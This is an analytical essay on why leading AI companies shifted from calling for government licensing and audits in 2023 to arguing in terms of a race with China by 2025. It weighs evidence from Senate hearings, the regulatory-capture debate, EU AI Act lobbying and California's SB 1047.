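# What drove AI companies' turn from oversight rhetoric to race rhetoric after 2023

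## What oversight rhetoric and race rhetoric are, and how dates can test a cause

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as well as Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In 2023 the heads of leading frontier developers asked governments to license and audit the most powerful AI systems, including their own. By 2025 most of them argued that rules must not slow the United States in a race with China. In 2026 several asked for binding rules again. Commentators have offered half a dozen causes for the turn between 2023 and 2025, most of them plausible. It is unclear which of these started the change, which kept it going, and which only coincided with it.

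### Two questions, four combinations

Oversight rhetoric means a company's public calls for binding government rules on its own industry, such as licences, mandatory tests or audits. A licence here is government permission a company needs before it trains or releases a model above a set level of computing power or capability. Race rhetoric means public statements that justify a policy by the need to stay ahead of China.

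Statements can be classified by whether the speaker asks for binding rules on its own industry and whether it argues from the need to beat China. A speaker can do either, both, or neither, as these four invented sentences show.

| Asks for binding rules on its own industry? | Argues from the need to beat China? | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Nobody, and that includes us, should release a model this powerful without a licence." |
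| No | Yes | "These state laws will bury our engineers in paperwork while China catches up." |
| Yes | Yes | "Congress should make every lab pass safety tests, because an American disaster would hand China the lead." |
| No | No | "Our models help doctors and teachers, and the consumer laws we have are enough." |

The "turn" can mean that a company stopped asking for binding rules or that it started using China as an argument, and either can happen without the other. A company that used to ask for licences and now only warns about China has made both changes, perhaps months apart and for unrelated reasons. Critics who accuse a company of wanting licences for selfish reasons may embarrass it into dropping the request, but they give it no reason to bring up China. A strong new Chinese model does give it a reason, but a company that worries about China can still ask for mandatory tests, as Anthropic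 has done.

Real statements are harder to classify than invented ones. An offer of voluntary cooperation is not oversight rhetoric, however responsible it sounds, because it binds nobody. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes a March 2025 submission to the federal government in which OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In its submission that month, Google asked for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Such a request counts as oversight rhetoric only if the national law would put duties on the company asking for it.

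Race rhetoric needs an equally careful definition, because patriotic talk about AI is much broader. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses and senators shared what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies do necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Some of the examples do not meet the definition of race rhetoric. Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven style of regulation, which is a claim about how to regulate and does not address who is ahead. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, came much closer when he asked senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Nvidia supplies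 the frontier developers but is not usually counted as one. Still, his remark shows that the race argument appeared in the oversight hearings, so the date it first appeared would explain little, and it is more useful to find when frontier developers made it their main argument.

### The proposed causes

Commentators have put forward six causes for the turn:

- Critics in 2023 accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, that is, of shaping rules to serve themselves and burden their rivals, and the accusation may have made licensing an awkward thing to ask for.
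- Lawmakers wrote concrete bills, above all the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 1047 of 2024, that would have turned a general request for rules into specific duties.
- The 2024 election brought in a president who wanted fewer rules for AI, and the companies adjusted to the government they had to deal with.
- Data centres demanded so much capital, land and electricity that the companies needed the goodwill of investors and officials, and rivalry with China was a persuasive reason to give it.
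- Chinese developers built models that came close to the American ones, and executives began to treat the race as real.
- Advocates of caution lost ground inside OpenAI while the public alarm that followed ChatGPT's release faded.

Several of these causes may have worked together, so ruling one out only modestly supports the others.

### What dates can show

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to test explanations of a single case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that bears on one explanation more than on another, often arranged chronologically. In Mahoney's account, the analyst establishes that a first event took place, then that a later outcome occurred, and finally that the first helped cause the second. The last stage is the hardest, but the earlier ones are easy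 to neglect, and Collier insists that nobody can trace a process without first taking good snapshots at specific moments. For the AI companies, that means checking each proposed cause against what a company was saying before and after it.

Timing works mostly as what Collier calls a hoop test. Failing the test rules a hypothesis out, but passing only keeps it in contention, because other hypotheses may pass too. If a company stops asking for licences in May, an unexpected event the following December cannot have started that change. Everything that happened the previous winter passes the test, including many events that had nothing to do with the change.

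Collier also describes a weaker test and a much stronger one, and illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". A dead racehorse trainer has a bill in his pocket for an expensive dress his wife knew nothing about, which suggests that he needed money and might have wanted to throw a race. Collier calls this a straw in the wind because it makes the suspicion more plausible but doesn't settle it. A lot of the evidence about AI companies is of this sort. A company that needs large sums for data centres has a motive to please whoever governs, but the motive explains its change of message only if something connects the two. The stronger test looks for a smoking gun, which here might be a dated internal memo in which executives decide to drop the licensing request and give their reason. Finding one would confirm the hypothesis, but failing to find one would weaken it only somewhat,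 and companies rarely publish such memos.

The order of events also separates initiating causes from reinforcing ones. An initiating cause is something without which the change would not have begun when it did, while a reinforcing cause strengthens or prolongs a change already under way. If a company drops its request for licences in May and a new president takes office the next January, the president did not initiate the change, but he may be the main reason the company never went back to its old position. Because the turn consists of two changes, one event can reinforce the retreat from binding rules and also initiate the talk about China.

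An initiating cause need not be sufficient by itself. *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* sorts the causes that historians use into five types, according to whether they are necessary or sufficient for the outcome. The type that probably fits this case best is the INUS cause. An INUS cause could not have produced the outcome alone, but it was a necessary part of a combination of causes that did, although a different combination might also have worked. For example, an accusation of selfish motives and an expensive bill might together lead a company to stop supporting licensing when neither would have done so alone. The question of which one was the cause would then have no good answer, and it is more useful to ask which one completed the combination, and when.

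An effect can come before its apparent cause through anticipation, when people expect an event and act on it early. Companies read opinion polls, so an executive who changes his tone in October may be responding to an election in November. Drafts of bills also circulate long before any vote. Anticipation can therefore explain why a change came before its supposed cause, but unless its use is limited, dates could never rule out a late event as a cause. A sensible limit is to accept anticipation only where outsiders can point to a public sign, earlier than the change, that the event was likely. Elections and bills easily meet this condition. A rival's surprise release of a strong model mostly does not, so an explanation based on a surprise faces a stricter test on dates than one based on an election.

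Two things that change together may also share a cause. Suppose a company's spending on data centres and its talk about China rise in the same year. The spending may have caused the talk, but improving models could have caused both, since better models make larger data centres worth building and make governments care more about which country leads in AI.

The order of events alone cannot show what caused a change in rhetoric, but comparing companies can help. An election happens to every American company at once, so if one company changed its message afterward and another did not, the election was not enough by itself, and differences between the two companies may help explain the change. Similarly, an upheaval inside OpenAI cannot explain a similar change at Google in the same months unless Google was following OpenAI's lead. That is a real possibility because there are few companies and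 they watch each other closely, so they cannot be treated as independent trials.

A reversal gives a further test. If a supposed cause is still in place when the companies return to their old message, it was not sufficient to hold them to the new one. In 2026, Chinese developers were still competing and data centres still needed money, yet several companies were again asking for binding rules. This weakens any claim that one of these pressures was enough to make a company oppose rules. Either could still have contributed, because a new shock can outweigh a continuing pressure, and a cause may start a change and then stop mattering.

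### The venue problem

Some of the best-known evidence for the turn is the Senate testimony that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in May 2023 and May 2025. The committee chooses a hearing's subject, witnesses and questions, so part of any difference between two hearings comes from the senators.

In the first transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), subcommittee chair Richard Blumenthal introduced a series of hearings "intended to write the rules of AI". He told Altman that the senators wanted him there because he had been constructive in drawing attention to AI's pitfalls as well as its promise. Senator Lindsey Graham later asked Altman whether his tools should need a licence. Altman proposed a new licensing agency when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms.

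Two years later, the prompts encouraged race rhetoric instead. The notice for the 2025 hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), said the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz opens with the claim that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Altman says in his opening statement that Cruz's words had inspired him. A witness whose opinions had not changed could have sounded quite different at the two hearings.

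A prompted answer is still worth something. Altman had suggested licensing and testing requirements in his 2023 opening statement, before any senator asked him a question. Christina Montgomery of IBM faced the same pressure from Graham and said that she did not think the country needed a new agency, so it was possible to refuse. Graham also brought up China, and Altman passed over the chance to argue from rivalry and spoke of standards and controls with global effect. (He had, however, called American leadership "critical" in his opening.)

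In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses, yes or no, whether they needed standards from NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." All four answered the same question in the same venue, so the difference came from the witnesses. This small example bears only loosely on oversight rhetoric, because a technical standard need not be binding.

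Documents that a company writes unprompted are better evidence of its own emphasis. When executives choose to publish an essay or a policy paper, they decide its subject and date, what goes first and what to leave out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, however, wrote their March 2025 submissions in response to the administration's request for comments on a planned AI strategy, whose stated purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Abiri's quotations show that Google welcomed that goal in the government's own words. As evidence, such submissions rank somewhere between a hearing answer and an essay, but they are easy to compare because several companies answered the same request in the same month.

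The venue is not wholly independent of the companies either. Leach describes industry witnesses laying out themes that senators then took up, so a senator's question may repeat an argument from lobbyists or earlier witnesses, including those of the company being questioned.

### What companies say, lobby for and believe

A company's public statements may differ from what it asks of legislators, and both may differ from what its leaders think. A September 2023 essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, describes an early example of the first difference. Altman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were pressing for AI regulation while large American companies were pleading with European lawmakers to exempt their general-purpose AI from the tightest rules. The essay does not name those companies, so it does not show that OpenAI or Meta said one thing and lobbied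 for another. But if a company had worked against binding rules all along, its public message after 2023 only came to match its lobbying, and what needs explaining is why its executives felt free to say openly what they had been asking for in private.

Belief is even harder to test as a cause. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build AI far beyond human ability will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. An executive who believes this has a sincere reason to race, but one who simply wants fewer rules can give the same speech. The paper also describes an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will lose control of such systems, and notes that many experts hedge between the two. Someone who gives weight to both could sincerely ask for mandatory audits and warn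 about China on the same day.

Speeches, policy papers and letters to legislators have dates, so we can trace when companies changed what they said and lobbied for, although some lobbying takes place in meetings that leave no public trace. These dates don't establish when an executive came to believe something. He may hold a conviction for years before it becomes useful to mention, or talk himself into it after the company has already changed its position. Judging whether leaders were sincere requires other evidence, such as private messages that come to light in a lawsuit.

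## The 2023 accusation that licensing calls sought regulatory capture

At the May 2023 hearing where Altman proposed a licensing agency, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, warned that heavy rules could keep small developers out and leave the market to large ones. In the following months, investors and developers of open models accused the companies calling for licensing of wanting that result. The accusation came before the companies retreated from licensing, so it could have contributed to the retreat, but it is harder to tell whether it did.

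### The argument and the companies' reply

The accusation starts from who would gain, and it has five steps:

1. A licence costs much the same for every applicant, because tests, lawyers and paperwork do not shrink with the size of the company.
2. A large company can easily bear that cost.
3. A start-up cannot, and neither can most developers of open models, which anyone may download and modify.
4. Licences therefore keep rivals out, and the large company gains more from their absence than it pays for its own licence.
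5. So a company that asks for licences is trying to protect its market.

If a licence cost $10 million, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2 percent of that revenue on it. A start-up that had raised $15 million would spend two thirds of its money before selling anything, and would probably never enter the market. The large company would gain from the requirement only if the business it would otherwise lose to such start-ups were worth more than the $10 million it paid.

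Developers of open models may be unable to meet a licence's conditions however much they spend, because once they publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), they cannot monitor its users or recall it.

In a podcast interview that summer, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), predicted that AI companies would need fleets of lawyers to satisfy a regulator and that the big ones would become a cartel under government protection (Fortune, 2023).

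The companies reply that the burden would not fall on small developers. Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses in 2023 what could go wrong with a new agency, and Altman answered that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not want to slow start-ups or open-source projects, although he said they would still have to comply with some things. In his opening statement, he had proposed licences only for models above a threshold of capability.

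With such a threshold, a start-up with a modest model needs no licence, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford the licence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar point from a think-tank economist, who said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry did not apply when a single training run costs a billion dollars. If the licence deters nobody, it only adds to the incumbent's expenses.

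This is a good reply, but it leaves some gaps. Training costs fall, so a start-up may be able to afford in a few years what only a few companies can afford now, and a fixed threshold would then apply to the start-up too. A threshold also does not help a large company that publishes its models, as Meta did. Incumbents can also use rules against each other. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices, which costs them little and forces competitors to match them. In the hearing, Altman described more than six months of safety work on GPT-4 before its release and said OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used. A company might say that to gain an advantage over Google, or because it sincerely believed its tests worked.

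### The critics and what they wanted

Marcus raised the risk of regulatory capture in his answer to Welch. He feared rules that looked like action but achieved little, and that burdened developers so heavily that only the big ones could cope. But he also wanted a Cabinet-level agency for AI, and he told the senators that anyone sitting next to Altman could see he was sincere about his fears.

Later in the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. He suggested that Congress let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more. Blumenthal predicted that company scientists would "run circles around" an agency without enough expertise of its own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that policymakers who know they don't understand a technology seek advice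 from the dominant companies, which have an interest in the answer.

Andreessen's charge was much more hostile. In June 2023, weeks after the hearing, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on a16z's website. The essay borrows economists' comparison of reform movements to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they believed alcohol was harmful, while bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win, and claimed that the banks American reforms were supposed to shrink after 2008 had become much larger. He saw no need for new laws because, he said, every harmful use of AI he had heard of was already illegal. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

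Andreessen had used the regulatory capture argument long before AI companies called for licensing. *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (Andreessen, 2014) called Utah's attempt to ban the start-up Zenefits a classic example of regulatory capture. His 2023 accusation applied a general view of regulation to AI and did not depend on any discovery about OpenAI.

Wei and colleagues also name Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, among those who raised concerns about regulatory capture in 2023, but they doubt that some of these accusations were sincere, because the accusers stood to gain from them. Andreessen's firm invests in companies that might have to pay for licences, and Meta and Hugging Face both depended on open models. But potential gain can't settle who was sincere, since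 it would count against the critics of licensing as well as its supporters.

The claim that compliance costs would favor large companies does not depend on anyone's motives. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* predicted in September 2023 that the rules Altman and Zuckerberg wanted would be expensive to follow and would protect the leading companies from start-ups, though it also criticized investors who fight regulation. At the time, Meta's chief executive was asking for regulation while its chief AI scientist was among those alleging regulatory capture.

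The critics wanted different policies. Marcus wanted an agency with independent scientists, Hawley wanted lawsuits, and Andreessen wanted no new AI laws. A company that took the criticism seriously could have stopped asking for licences and supported independent testing or a right to sue instead. Only Andreessen's criticism implied that it should stop asking for any binding rules.

### What counts as capture

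Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Showing capture therefore requires evidence of both a bad outcome and the influence that produced it. Lobbying for a rule that turns out to benefit the public is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that legislators write without industry influence. Congress enacted no AI licensing requirement in 2023, so the companies could at most have attempted capture.

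The study's 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024, give little support even to the accusation that companies were attempting regulatory capture. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy reflected capture, though many were concerned about industry's influence. Companies' use of policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. In one, a think tank executive said that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory moats, meaning rules that protect them from competitors, because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason would weaken as sales grew.

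The researchers contacted nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so their evidence about motives comes from informed outsiders. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator and treats capture as a serious danger, but it observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulatory structures rather than seeking new barriers to competition.

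Most of the interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture covers this, although they note that most commentators on AI use the term only for incumbents who support strict rules to block competitors. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also takes a broad view, and treats the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law. By this standard, a company that talks a government out of binding rules is at least as open to the charge of capture as one that asks for a licence. A company that moved from the 2023 position to the 2025 one would therefore have escaped the charge only in the narrow sense that was common in 2023.

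### Whether embarrassment ended the requests

If the accusation caused the retreat, the simplest explanation is that it made licences embarrassing to ask for. The companies would then have gone quiet fairly soon, but in September 2023, three months after Andreessen's essay, Altman and Zuckerberg were still pressing for AI regulation. By March 2025 OpenAI was proposing a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In the eighteen months between, legislators wrote bills and the country held an election, so the accusation was only one of several pressures on the company. It may have worked slowly, as executives found that asking for licences won them less goodwill than they had expected, but the dates give no particular reason to think so.

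If embarrassment over the capture accusation explained the retreat, we would also expect companies to have retreated more from licensing than from liability. The accusation applies most strongly to licences, because a company needs one before it can compete. It applies much less to a right to sue, since a small company pays nothing unless somebody takes it to court, and a rich company is a more attractive defendant. When Hawley raised lawsuits in 2023, Altman seemed unsure what they would add to existing law, but he agreed that clearer laws about the technology and consumer protection would be good. A company that only wanted to escape the accusation could have built on that answer. OpenAI's voluntary proposal in 2025 gave up more than the critics' argument about licences required.

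The accusation was a problem for every company that supported strict rules, yet Anthropic kept asking for mandatory tests. People were still making the accusation in 2026, when several companies again asked for binding rules. Embarrassment was therefore not enough to silence a company that had other reasons to speak, though it could still have contributed to the shift in rhetoric together with other causes.

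Evidence from inside the companies could settle whether their calls for licensing sought regulatory capture, but the accusers supplied none. In his essay, Andreessen argues from the history of reform movements and from what people are paid to say. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since made some private papers public. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026) reports that a lawyer questioned Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, about a journal entry on the company's possible conversion into a for-profit, in which he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The entry is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because a wish for money could lead an executive either to call for licensing or to stop calling for it.

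### Whether the companies wanted protection and gave up on it

The accusation might instead have been true. If so, the companies asked for licences because they expected protection from rivals, and they lost interest once no protective licence was on offer. Their interests would then explain both why they asked and why they stopped, whether or not critics shamed them.

This account would explain the turn without any change in what the companies wanted. But it fits Altman's actual proposal badly, because a rule that spares start-ups gives up much of the protection the companies supposedly wanted. It fits his answer to Senator Cory Booker in the same hearing somewhat better. When Booker asked about the danger of a few companies dominating AI, Altman said there were benefits and dangers, since consumers needed choice but a small number of leading developers would be easier to watch. That is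 a reasonable point about oversight, but it also serves the interests of a leading developer.

Someone who believes the accusation can reply that it is easy to offer start-ups an exemption when no bill exists. Wei and colleagues do note that many industry players who support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But if the companies opposed binding rules in private, they were probably asking for them in public to earn goodwill, not to keep rivals out through licensing. Executives could therefore have been insincere in 2023 even if the capture theory is wrong.

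Companies' responses to a bill that binds the largest developers and spares small ones would help distinguish the two theories from each other and from the possibility that the companies were sincere. A company seeking protection from competition would find little in the bill worth supporting. A company seeking goodwill would praise its aims and lobby against it. A sincere company might dispute the details, since bills are often badly drafted, but it should be able to name a version it would accept. General statements like those in the 2023 hearing are consistent with all three explanations.

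### From critic to official

The accusation could also have mattered because the people who made it gained power over policy. If the government adopts a critic's view, a company has to consider how much calling for licensing would hurt its standing with officials whose help it needs.

In 2023 a16z announced that it would donate to candidates who shared its views and oppose those who aimed to "kill America's advanced technological future". One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In a later post that repeats the comparison with Baptists and bootleggers, a16z says that this dynamic is why it built its policy and political programme. Legislators who supported licensing thus risked the firm's political opposition about a year before the 2024 election.

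David Sacks, a venture capitalist, later became the White House's AI and crypto czar and in that role described a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Platformer reports. Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast that Wei and colleagues cite among the places where people discussed capture in 2023. Their interviewees worried mostly about congressional staff who leave to lobby for AI companies, but the researchers' definition of this "revolving door" also covers people who move from industry into government, as Sacks did. By that definition, his appointment was itself a channel through which one part of the industry could influence policy.

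Government suspicion explains better than embarrassment why AI companies did not return to calling for licensing after the 2024 election. A chief executive who asked for a licence in 2023 risked a hostile essay, but in 2025 he risked confirming the government's suspicions about his company.

The critics' rise to power is a much weaker explanation for how the retreat began. Sacks held no office in 2023 or 2024, so if companies were already backing away then, his appointment could have started the retreat only if they anticipated it. The a16z announcement showed publicly that opponents of regulation would spend money on elections, but companies could not tell from it who would win or whom the winner would appoint. More plausibly, the critics' rise reinforced a change already under way.

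Later events also fit this account, though only loosely. By the spring of 2026 Sacks had left his post for a presidential advisory council, and the administration was considering government reviews of new models before their release. That year several companies again asked for binding rules. The departure of a hostile official may have made it safer to ask. But Platformer attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, and more dangerous models could also have changed the companies' minds, whoever held Sacks's post.

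### The China argument

The accusation alone could explain why companies retreated from licensing, but not why they brought up China. Andreessen's essay, however, combined it with an argument for racing. He called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest single risk, and urged the United States and its allies to push AI into their economies as fast as they could. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises his plan for Western dominance, in which large companies and start-ups would build aggressively without government interference, open-source AI would spread without barriers, and the big companies would be prevented from forming a cartel. An accused company could say that licences would help China without raising questions about why it had wanted them, whereas calling them a mistake because they shut out start-ups would lend weight to the accusation.

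There is no direct evidence that any company reasoned this way, and Altman did not need Andreessen to suggest the argument about China. When Welch asked about the perils of an agency in May 2023, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress, and then raised the burden on start-ups. He still wanted an agency and was cautioning about its design, but his answer shows that he knew the argument before the accusation became widespread.

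By early 2024, companies were using the argument about a race with China to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues report, partly from an interview with grantmakers at a philanthropic foundation, that corporate actors regularly told policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States could win an arms race with China. The report doesn't separate frontier developers from investors like Andreessen, who had opposed regulation all along, so it can't be used to date a change at OpenAI or Google. It shows that the race argument was already common in Washington before the critics of licensing held office. Once in office, those critics distrusted requests for licences and were receptive to warnings about China, so a company could please them on both counts by changing its message.

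## Rules that would have bound the companies: the EU AI Act and SB 1047

AI companies' requests for regulation faced their first real tests when lawmakers in the European Union, and then in California, wrote rules with specific duties and penalties. Several companies tried to soften or stop those rules. This suggests that companies favor regulation in general but resist specific, enforceable bills, which could explain the turn without embarrassment, an election or a Chinese rival.

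According to this argument, a company risks little by calling for regulation in general, because it commits to no particular rule and can say of any actual proposal that it had something else in mind. A specific bill would expose the company to lawsuits and fines, and might delay a release until tests are finished. Companies should therefore oppose the bills that would bind them, whatever is happening in elections or in Chinese laboratories. If these burdens fully explain the opposition, companies that face the same duties should also react in much the same way, and general calls for regulation should return after a bill dies, since they again carry little risk.

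### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, including traceability and human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". Early drafts suggested that general-purpose systems belonged in that class. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents that TIME magazine obtained through freedom of information requests to show how OpenAI fought the idea. Three of its employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page paper asking for several changes:

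- OpenAI did not want lawmakers to treat its general-purpose systems, such as the language model GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, as high risk by default. It argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although people could put it to high-risk uses.
- It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling requirements were enough.
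- It wanted providers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for officials to assess the change.
- It wanted exceptions within education and employment, for example for software that drafts exam questions or job descriptions.

OpenAI got much of this in the version that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023. That version no longer classed general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it dropped the amendment about human-looking output. Instead, it gave providers of "foundation models" (powerful systems trained on large quantities of data) a shorter list of duties. They had to prevent illegal content, disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material, and assess risks. Perrigo calls this the final text, but a last round of negotiations followed.

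An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had written the paper at policymakers' request, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had supported the separate category for foundation models and still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The reply is partly fair. OpenAI asked for a narrower law and did not try to kill it, and one can reasonably argue for regulating dangerous uses rather than the general tool behind them. The documents also don't show that OpenAI caused the changes, since Microsoft and Google were lobbying for a lighter burden too. But the company's paper suggested that its own precautions should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that companies ask politicians to regulate them, then refuse when someone proposes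 making their existing practices the legal minimum.

The documents tie OpenAI by name to the European lobbying that critics complained of in 2023. They also weaken the argument that the company's general support for regulation turned into opposition to specific laws, because OpenAI resisted a specific law in 2022, months before Altman asked the Senate for licences. In the same month as that testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he later withdrew. OpenAI held both positions at once, expressing its support mostly in public and its opposition mostly in private. The European record therefore can't explain why its public message changed, but it does make OpenAI's reaction to an American bill less surprising.

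### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The version that lawmakers passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training used both more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could reset the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

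The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and also mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. A developer's duties came in stages:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer had to publish it, leaving out trade secrets and other sensitive material.
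2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
3. Every year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted report. It also had to send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.
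4. After a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, it had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

The Attorney General would enforce these duties in court. If a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The Attorney General could also seek damages and ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was harmed. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the regulations that the state's Government Operations Agency issued under the bill.

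Under SB 1047, a developer would have written its own safety protocol, decided without a licence whether a model was safe enough to release, and answered for that decision afterwards. In that respect the bill required less of OpenAI than the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023. But federal licensing was still hypothetical, whereas the bill would have allowed California's Attorney General to sue.

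### How the bill changed before the veto

Early versions of SB 1047 were stricter about what a developer had to conclude before training. The law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes a "positive safety determination", meaning a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' certifications and issue guidance.

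The Senate approved the bill 32–1 in May (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed outside audits starting in 2028 and put the division under the new board. By August the Assembly had abolished the division and limited what the state could do before any harm occurred. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of running tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, as the July text had required. Wiener said the August changes took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Not all the amendments favored the companies, since audits would now start in 2026 instead of 2028.

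The Assembly passed the final version of SB 1047 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. The bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Earlier that year he had warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much, but he also said the state had an obligation to lead.

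### What the companies wrote

Meta objected first, in a June letter to Wiener from its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests it required. Sherman also argued that the bill placed unrealistic obligations on developers of open models and would discourage small businesses. The Markup reports that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop and deploy AI.

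Anthropic, by contrast, offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, in a July letter from its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, to the chair of an Assembly committee (Anthropic, 2024). Among many changes, it wanted companies to decide what went into their own safety protocols, with little enforcement before a catastrophe. It also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop the checks on cloud customers, and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. In return, it proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if a weak protocol had materially contributed to it, even when someone else had misused the model.

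The final text linked liability to the quality of a company's protocol, as Anthropic wanted, but kept the 72-hour deadline and the customer checks. On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. In that second letter, Anthropic (2024) called the compliance burden feasible for companies like itself. Amodei saw an advantage in compulsory protocols, because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests. He still worried that vague audit rules might distract companies from the main risks.

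The same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. In the letter, OpenAI (2024), he praised the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. He cited national security, because federal agencies have the expertise on biological or nuclear threats, and competitiveness, because engineers and companies might leave California. He also wrote that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China".

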